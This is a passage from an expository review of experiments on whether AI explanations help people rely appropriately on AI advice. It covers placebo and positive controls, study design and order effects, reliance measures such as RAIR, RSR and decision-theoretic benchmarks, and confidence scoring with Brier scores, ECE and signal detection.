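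Experts were more likely to notice poor explanations, but this made little difference to their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases under seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. Two conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features of the transaction or irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts rated the available information as worse with these than with no explanation. But their decisions lost 9.0% of possible revenue with random explanations and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 8.9% with the system's risk score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% with three real explanation methods. None of the real methods differed significantly from the score alone.

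### Length, reading time and persuasive wording

If a real explanation runs to 115 words and its placebo to 9, length could explain any difference in people's confidence between them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a language model's answers were right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with the phrase alone.

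An explanation may help only because it keeps people on the case for longer, so time needs a similar check. Chu and colleagues could largely rule this out because people spent 5.9 seconds per photograph with genuine heat maps and 5.7 seconds when guessing alone. A stricter control sets the same minimum viewing time for everyone. Recorded times are only a rough guide to reading, however. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) logged how long each explanation stayed on screen and cautions that this measures exposure, not necessarily active reading.

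Wording is harder to hold constant. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They then made their own choice, rated their confidence and learned the right answer. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions after some practice, with 40 participants for each combination of task and condition.

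The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, and the researchers found no evidence that the explanations substantially changed calibration. People did follow the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. But the increase for mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the effect of extremely persuasive ones was weaker still, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

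An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy because much of it occurred in cases where the AI was wrong. When participants saw only the prediction, they were fairly good at following correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and explanations of every style seemed to weaken this ability.

The explanations were of similar length and supported the same predictions, so neither length nor prediction explains the differences between styles. The reasons could still have differed, because GPT-4o wrote each version from a separate prompt. A cleaner test would keep the reasons the same and change only the style. The study also had no placebo explanation, so it can't show whether reliance rose because of the reasons given or because a paragraph was present.

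### A positive control

When an explanation makes no difference, it may be useless, or the experiment may have been unable to detect any benefit. A positive control, an explanation that the researcher builds to be highly informative, helps to distinguish these possibilities. People who receive it should do well. If they don't, a null result for the ordinary explanations is only weak evidence that they are useless.

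*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included a positive control, which failed. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning. In one task, they chose which of two image classifiers was more likely to detect trains and buses correctly. One had been trained on mislabelled pictures and mostly detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's answer.

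Some participants saw heat maps from one of two standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Others saw an "oracle", an artificial heat map that followed simple rules. In the first task, participants could always find the right choice by comparing the oracle maps for the two classifiers. In the second, the oracle highlighted a vehicle when the classifier had detected one and placed its highlights at random when the classifier had not. This was a strong hint but did not always determine the answer.

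With the oracle available throughout, participants were 75.6% accurate at choosing a classifier, compared with 67.8% for people without explanations (p = .249). On the blurring task, they were 68.1% accurate, compared with 56.9% (p = .171). Neither gain was significant. When participants saw explanations only while studying the examples, accuracy at choosing a classifier was higher with SmoothGrad (80.0%) than with the oracle (72.2%).

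The most obvious problem is the small sample. The study split 43 people across seven conditions, or about six in each. The reported margins of error, around 10 points, are also too narrow. They are about the size expected if every answer came from a different person, but each participant gave at least 12 answers per task. The gains of 8 and 11 points for the oracle could still be real.

Size may not be the only problem, because participants interpreted the oracle in very different ways. One concluded that a classifier "looks for long horizontal smears". Participants may not know how to find the answer in a map even when it is there, so a positive control needs instructions and a pilot test to confirm that they can use it.

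Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. This was true of the oracle on one task, where 5 of 12 people mentioned the confusion with other vehicles, compared with 1 of 6 without explanations. On the blurring task, however, 5 of the 6 people without explanations noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 4 of the 12 with the oracle.

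The experiment is therefore weak evidence against heat maps, but Lukassen and colleagues treat it as stronger in a 2026 paper. They cite it among the findings that visual explanations often fail to improve decisions, and say that it extends those findings to oracle maps. The accurate heat map in the curve-sorting experiment by Baer and colleagues is a more successful positive control. It helped enough people to rule out an impossible test as the reason for the poor scores with less accurate maps.

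### One condition per person, or all of them

Each participant sees one condition in a between-person design and all of the conditions in a within-person design. Rong and colleagues found that slightly over 55% of the user studies in their survey were between-person.

Within-person designs need fewer participants. People differ greatly in ability and effort, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) randomly divided 1,277 people among seven conditions, whereas *Learning from How Users Interpret* compared four versions of an explanation with only 122 people, because everyone saw all four. No participant saw the same situation twice. The researchers paired versions with situations using a Latin square, a grid in which each version appears once in every row and column, and rotated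 the order of the situations. The resulting 16 schedules spread the effects of order and of easy situations across the versions.

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) shows that reversing the order of conditions for half the participants corrects for order effects only if carry-over is symmetric, meaning that each condition affects the next one equally. Explanations are likely to violate this assumption because they are supposed to teach people something, and people carry what they learn into the next condition.

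Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and people who have seen it keep half of the gain when it disappears:

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, then explanation | 60% | 70% |
| Explanation, then no explanation | 70% | 65% |

The first half shows the true effect of 10 points, but the second shows only 5 because the people who now have no explanation still remember the one they had. Averaging the halves gives 7.5, and recruiting more people won't correct the error. If everyone had instead improved by 4 points with practice, that improvement would have cancelled out.

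Ho and Min suggest a break between conditions to let earlier effects fade. This may help with fatigue, but it won't make people forget a useful rule from the first condition. Because people are randomly assigned to their first condition, the first half is also a between-person experiment. Researchers can report it separately and check whether the second half gives similar results. Hase and Bansal always put explanations last, which avoided carry-over from explanations but mixed their effect with that of practice.

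The fraud study did not balance the order of its conditions, which may have distorted its timing results. With only three analysts, every analyst had to work under every condition, and the explanation conditions ran one after another. Decisions took 67.3 seconds on average with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, which came first, and 56.3 seconds with random explanations, which came near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then, so TreeSHAP may not take longer to use than random explanations.

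The order of cases can matter in either design. Earlier research found that people tend to rely too much on a system if they see its successes first, and to underrate it if they see its errors first. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, with 713 people in two experiments. Participants checked boxes that a fictitious AI had drawn around blurred faces, and moved the boxes they thought were wrong. In the first experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time overall, but halfway through, its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the AI, and no detectable effect on how accurate or trustworthy they later said it was. When the change came between two separate sessions, order did not affect agreement either. Shuffling the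 cases separately for each participant is easy and keeps even a small order effect from favouring one condition.

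## Decision tasks and appropriate reliance

People usually consult an AI system to help them decide something, such as whether to block a payment or order a biopsy. A decision task recreates that situation. Participants see a case and the system's advice, then give their own answer, which is scored against the truth. In a simulation test, by contrast, participants predict the system's answer, and a correct prediction earns a point even when the system is wrong.

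### When a simpler task misleads

Researchers have often used simulation tests assuming that an explanation that helps people predict a system will also help them make decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by using the same material for prediction and decision tasks.

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up at least a given share of its nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's classification. In the other, 102 people classified the plates on their own or with help, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four plates that the AI classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.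 Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The prediction experiment alone suggested that the two explanations were equally informative and that users would prefer the similar plates. In the decision experiment, most participants preferred the ingredient lists, but they overruled wrong advice significantly more often with the similar plates (p = .01).

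Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, but people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the plates, eight preferred explanations that showed similar plates, as participants had in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them pay attention to the explanations, but the sample is too small to be sure.

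The result is stronger evidence against this prediction task than against simulation in general. Participants could see the explanation and knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by assuming the AI was always right. A test on new cases, balanced like Hase and Bansal's, might have shown a difference between the two explanations.

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68% with the recommendation alone to 74%, just below the 75% that users would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

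### Measuring what people do with advice

Overall accuracy combines two things that an explanation can affect separately. Agreement with correct advice is the share of correct-advice cases in which the person's final answer matches the advice. Recovery from wrong advice is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's final answer is nevertheless right. If the advice is right in a share p of cases,

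accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

Johnson defines underreliance as 1 minus agreement and overreliance as 1 minus recovery. Recovery also depends on the number of possible answers. Anyone who rejects wrong advice on a yes/no question is right, but with eight options a person can reject the advice and still choose wrongly. Low recovery therefore doesn't always mean that people trusted the system.

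Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that participants answer each question twice, before and after seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

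CAᵢ equals 1 if the person's initial answer to case i is wrong and the advice is right, and CAIRᵢ equals 1 if the person's final answer is also right in such a case. IAᵢ equals 1 if the initial answer is right and the advice is wrong, and CSRᵢ equals 1 if the final answer is also right in such a case. All four are 0 otherwise.

Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer and gets correct advice in 40 cases, and switches to the right answer in 28 of them. The participant's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 28/40, or 70%. In another 20 cases, the participant starts with the right answer and gets wrong advice, and keeps the right answer in 8 of them. The participant's relative self-reliance (RSR) is 8/20, or 40%.

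Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, so a rise in one measure is hard to interpret without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on features. They also lowered RSR by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. People probably became more willing to follow advice in general. Signal detection measures separate that willingness from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

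Both measures leave out cases where the initial answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, so they can be based on very few answers per person. Terms also vary between schemes. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

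### How the task shapes the result

An explanation can help people catch a mistake if it gives them something to check. In one example from the food experiment, anyone who compared the photographs of similar plates could see that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

When people can't check an AI's answer, an explanation may give them another reason to agree with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not these were right. People overrelied less when sources were cited or when wrong explanations were inconsistent. When participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) could open the documents behind an AI's answer, they overwhelmingly named this evidence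 as their most useful source of information. Their preference doesn't show whether the evidence improved their decisions.

Explanations can also take attention away from checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's recommendations about a shift plan. They looked less at the plan itself when explanations were on screen. They valued the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly.

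The same change in people's behaviour can raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people more compliant, so that agreement with correct advice rises from 80% to 90% and recovery from wrong advice falls from 40% to 30%. If the advice is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 76% to 84%. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls from 56% to 54%. Researchers often include many errors so that they can measure recovery, which makes it important to report agreement and recovery separately.

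How much a system can help a person also depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose each is right on 60 cases out of 100. If they fail on the same 40, choosing between their answers can't help. If their errors never coincide, at least one of them is right on every case, and a person who could always tell which one to trust would score 100%. For this reason, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) values a system by the information that it and the person have jointly, instead of by the system's accuracy alone. A very accurate system may add little if it mostly repeats what the person already knows.

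Johnson tested whether higher stakes make people more careful by asking 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%.

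With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but overrelied significantly more. Its median RSR was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group (p = .054), while RAIR hardly differed. Johnson suggests that people who can't confirm their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure. But the severity of the disease, the size of the bonus and the accuracy target changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The AI was right on only 70% of the cases, and a 90% target may itself have pushed unsure participants towards the AI's advice.

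### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments and found that the value of explanations differed sharply between tasks. Two experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece from eight options. The third used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

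In the staged experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then again after seeing an explanation. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate. Seeing the explanation afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Some of that rise in confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, because the explanation always came last and no group answered a third time without one.

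A closer analysis covers 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of participants' answers were right both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. There was no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors.

Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate. The percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of these 206 disagreements, or 52%. A system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it is right when a person disagrees with it. Participants relied partly on how sure they already were. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest.

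The next experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group had no AI. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or a probability for each option. The AI gave each person in these four groups six correct answers and four incorrect ones.

Participants recovered from wrong advice 16.2% of the time with written explanations and 37.5% of the time with probabilities. Each group had 20 people who saw four errors each, so these rates represent 13 and 30 cases out of 80. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .055), but a real effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. No kind of extra support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

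The comparison has another problem that a larger sample would not fix: the advice came from different models. The written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the heat maps and probabilities accompanied answers from DCNet, a neural network trained on RAVEN puzzles. People who saw only an answer got half of their advice from each model. Cohen and colleagues also selected the puzzles separately for each condition to obtain the right number of errors. The written-explanation group may have recovered less often because Claude's mistakes were more tempting or because the group got harder puzzles.

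The most accurate method on the puzzles was a rule that accepted DCNet's answer when the top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the rule's accuracy after the experiment, using the responses of the group that saw probabilities. The result suggests that deciding when to ask a person can work better than leaving the person to judge every piece of advice, but it needs a test with new participants.

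The comparison was cleaner in the LSAT experiment because all the AI answers came from ChatGPT-5. Each of the 80 participants answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six. Accuracy was 72.5% with the AI's written explanations, 55.5% with explanations written by people, 48.5% with the answer alone and 47.0% with probabilities. It was significantly higher with the AI's explanations than in each of the other three conditions.

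Participants who saw the AI's explanations also did better than the AI, and they could not have done so by agreeing with it more often. Even if they accepted all six of its correct answers, they must have averaged at least 1.25 correct answers on the four questions it got wrong, a recovery rate of at least 31%.

Cohen and colleagues think written explanations suit the LSAT because the task is verbal, whereas people solving a visual puzzle have to translate words back into shapes. The content of the explanations may be just as important. The researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to briefly explain every answer option, so participants could read about the alternatives to the one it recommended. These explanations may have worked as a short lesson on the question, which would help even a reader who learned nothing about why the AI chose its answer.

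The results for probabilities also reflect the models as much as the tasks. DCNet's probabilities tracked its accuracy on the visual puzzles fairly well, but ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen LSAT answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right, so participants could learn little from that probability.

Cohen and colleagues posted the paper in April 2026 and softened their claim when they revised it. In the discussion, they describe a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their performance. The abstract of the August version calls probabilities' lead on the visual puzzles "descriptive", concludes that the best support depends on the task, and doesn't mention a paradox. That conclusion fits the evidence better, because a general paradox is hard to reconcile with a gain of 24 percentage points on the LSAT.

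### How much better reliance could add

Low recovery doesn't prove that people relied on a system badly. If advice is right 90% of the time and nothing about a case reveals whether the advice is wrong, a person who can't do better alone should always follow it, even though their recovery will be zero. A fair measure has to account for what the person could have known before learning the answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare participants with an imaginary ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the more likely one.

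Suppose advice is right 80% of the time in half the cases and 40% of the time in the other half. A person working alone is right 60% of the time in both halves. The accuracy of a few possible policies is then:

| Policy | Cases with better advice | Cases with worse advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the advice | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always follow it | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Follow it in a random half of cases | 70% | 50% | 60% |
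| Follow it only where it is better | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The baseline is 60%, the score of the best fixed policy (always trusting the AI or always trusting oneself), and the benchmark is 70%, the score of the ideal decision-maker. Better reliance can therefore add at most 10 points if the type of case is the only clue to whether the advice is right. A gain of 4 points would be 40% of what was possible. An explanation could add more than 10 points only by doing something else, such as improving people's own answers or helping them check individual pieces of advice.

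Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall between two causes. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer]

They then calculate Rᵐ, the best score anyone could achieve at that reliance level by following the advice in the most suitable cases. With R∅ as the baseline, R as the benchmark and B as the participants' actual score,

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R∅)

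discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R∅)

In the example, someone who always follows the advice loses all 10 points through reliance, because no one who follows it that often can score above 60%. Someone who follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker, but in random cases, also scores 60% but loses all 10 points through discrimination. The first person needs to follow the advice less often, while the second needs help telling the two types of case apart.

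Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, from 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on LSAT questions and found that explanations didn't improve accuracy. They suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed this, but found that the excess reliance reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little.

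In another of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so an explanation had almost no chance of making people and AI together better than the AI alone. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a more appropriate reliance level but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Requiring an initial answer, as RAIR and RSR do, may therefore change the behaviour they measure.

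The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main estimates assume the ideal decision-maker already knows the outcome of each case, which exaggerates how much people could have gained. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem.

Later work applies the same approach to explanations. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that a perfectly rational person who already has the case and the system's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. Such an explanation can help real people only by making information they already have easier to use. The proof doesn't apply to a document the person hasn't seen, which may contain new information.

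An explanation's value for a decision can be measured in three ways. The theoretical value is the most anyone could gain by using all the information in the case instead of relying on general odds. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much decisions improve when people receive the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment. Researchers can calculate the theoretical value before recruiting anyone, and drop a task that leaves too little to gain.

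For example, the researchers score a biopsy decision as 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none, and 0.5 if the doctor doesn't order one. They use hospital records and X-rays to estimate a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. Explanations could therefore help on this task, though the figure doesn't show that any particular method will. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a related measure of how much a piece of information could improve the decisions a person or an AI already makes.

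### Can explanations improve reliance?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations added to an opaque system after the fact can't give users the right amount of trust. They treat such an explanation as a second, simpler model of the system. If it matched the system completely, the system would already be understandable without it. The explanation must therefore differ from the system, or leave users unsure whether it does. They would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, so that people can rely on the system's record.

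This argument shows that users can't take an explanation on faith. An imperfect explanation can still help them tell reliable advice from unreliable advice, and experiments can test whether it does.

Many experiments support the pessimistic view. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that combined an AI's assessments of photographs and specifications. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but people overrode wrong advice in only about 38% to 40% of cases, whether or not they saw explanations.

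Some participants also saw the separate assessments. They followed the advice more often when the two agreed, even though the researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time in either case. In ordinary use, agreement may be a better sign that advice is right, so the experiment's design partly caused the mistake.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment based on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Another method improved decisions by highlighting passages that the documents had in common. These highlights directed people to evidence they could judge for themselves and did not explain the model.

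The LSAT result is the strongest evidence here that explanations can improve reliance. Participants who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations must have corrected a fair share of its mistakes, so they did more than defer to it. The experiment needs repeating because it had only 20 people per group and ten questions. The result also gives some support to Afroogh and colleagues' emphasis on checking, because a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. Such an argument can help the reader even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

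Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a similar pattern among 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses, so the teams had much to gain from combining their knowledge with the AIs' answers.

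In a study by Gor and colleagues, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The AI was right more often when it cited evidence, so teams had good reason to respond to such citations. People were also drawn to surface features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. But the study did not assign explanations at random, and easier questions may have produced both better explanations and better decisions. The researchers tested 57 features of the explanations, enough for some to look important by chance. When they coded the reasons teams gave for revising their answers, explanations accounted for only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AIs.

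Other questions in the tournament required teams to delegate by deciding in advance whether to let an AI answer on its own or to mute it, so they had no answer or explanation to inspect. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points. An explanation of a single answer comes too late for this kind of decision, because teams need to know beforehand where a system is likely to fail.

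## Measuring confidence against accuracy

Two people may both accept an AI's answer even though one is almost certain it is right and the other is mostly guessing. If acting on a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the unsure person has a reason to check first. To test whether an explanation leaves people appropriately confident, experimenters have to ask them how sure they are and compare their replies with how often they are right.

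### Asking how sure people are

Experimenters can ask people to state their confidence as a probability or as a rating. They can compare a probability with how often people are right, but a rating from 1 to 5 only puts judgements in order. Hong and Roth's volunteers, for example, averaged 4.38 out of 5 after seeing GPT-4's explanations. Because points on that scale don't correspond to percentages, experimenters can't tell from the ratings whether 4.38 was too high.

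A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't necessarily measure probability either. Participants in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) judged which of two colours was more common in a field of moving dots, then rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (total certainty). A pure guess between two colours is right half the time, so 0 means a 50% probability of being right. If participants were guessing which of four goals an agent is pursuing, 0 would mean 25%.

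The question also has to make clear what the confidence is about. Someone who is 90% sure that the AI is wrong is very confident in their own judgement but gives the AI's answer only a 10% chance of being right.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

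People get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by saying what they believe. A person who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. A researcher can therefore tie a bonus to the score without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

If the researcher groups the answers by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

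Brier = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (ōₖ − ō)²

base uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Group k contains the nₖ answers that received probability pₖ. ōₖ is the share of them that are right, and ō is the share right overall. Resolution is high when the answers people trust are right much more often than the answers they doubt. Base uncertainty depends only on the system's accuracy. It is 0.25 if half the answers are right and 0.09 if 90% are, so raw Brier scores from studies with different error rates are not comparable. *Weighted Brier Score Decompositions for Topically Heterogenous Forecasting Tournaments* notes that researchers often have to round people's probabilities to form the groups, and that the resulting estimates of the score's parts are biased.

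Three hypothetical people judge the same 100 AI answers, half of which are right. The first gives every answer a 50% chance of being right. The other two sort the answers into the same two piles of 50, one with 40 right answers and the other with 10, but assign different probabilities to the piles.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
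| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% for the better pile, 20% for the worse | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100% for the better pile, 60% for the worse | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't help in deciding which answers to check. The person who says 100% or 60% has the worst Brier score of the three, but tells good answers from bad ones as well as the person who says 80% or 20%.

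The last column measures discrimination, the ability to tell cases where the system is right from cases where it is wrong. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Because AUC uses only the order of the ratings, researchers can also calculate it from a five-point scale.

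Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that forecasters can correct calibration afterwards using the record of what happened, but can't improve resolution this way. Anyone who knew the overconfident person's record could read "100%" as 80% and "60%" as 20%, but could recover nothing from the person who always says 50%. An explanation that improves only calibration may have taught people no more than the system's overall error rate, which they could have learned from a single sentence.

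### Expected calibration error

Many studies report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the Brier score's calibration term. Researchers divide the confidence scale into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across them:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Bin m contains nₘ answers, and the formula compares their average confidence with the share that are correct. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of each gap, so an ECE of 0.10 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence shows which predominates.

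The choice of bins can greatly change the result. If someone makes 50 judgements at 62% confidence and gets 39 right, and makes another 50 at 78% confidence and gets 31 right, they are more accurate when they are less confident. But in a single bin from 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. With two bins it is 0.16. The effect is usually smaller in data from real systems. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on one test differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model, like people, favoured round numbers and gave most of its answers a confidence of 90, 95 or 100.

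Narrow bins can make the estimate less reliable, because each holds fewer judgements. If a perfectly calibrated person gives four answers at 75%, the share that turn out right will differ from 75% by an average of 16 percentage points by chance. With 100 answers, the average difference is about 3 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a classifier to the confidence scores. An experiment with 20 or 40 judgements per person can seldom measure an individual's ECE. Pooling people's judgements gives more data but can hide opposite errors. If two people both say 80%, and one is always right while the other is right 60% of the time, their pooled judgements look perfectly calibrated.

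### Ability to discriminate and readiness to accept

When people simply say whether an AI's answer is right, an explanation can improve their judgement or just make them say yes more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates these effects. Let H be the share of correct answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then:

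d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and it grows as the acceptance rate for correct answers rises above the rate for wrong ones. The criterion, c, is negative for someone inclined to accept and positive for someone inclined to reject.

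A person who accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. If an explanation raises those rates to 84% and 50%, d′ is still 1 but c falls to −0.5. A researcher who looked only at correct answers would see a 15-point improvement, although the person is no better at spotting errors.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used these measures to check for such a shift. During training, analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them just to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = .003), while c moved by only 0.12 towards answering "AI" (p = .230). The training therefore improved their ability to tell the images apart, though it may also have shifted their criterion a little.

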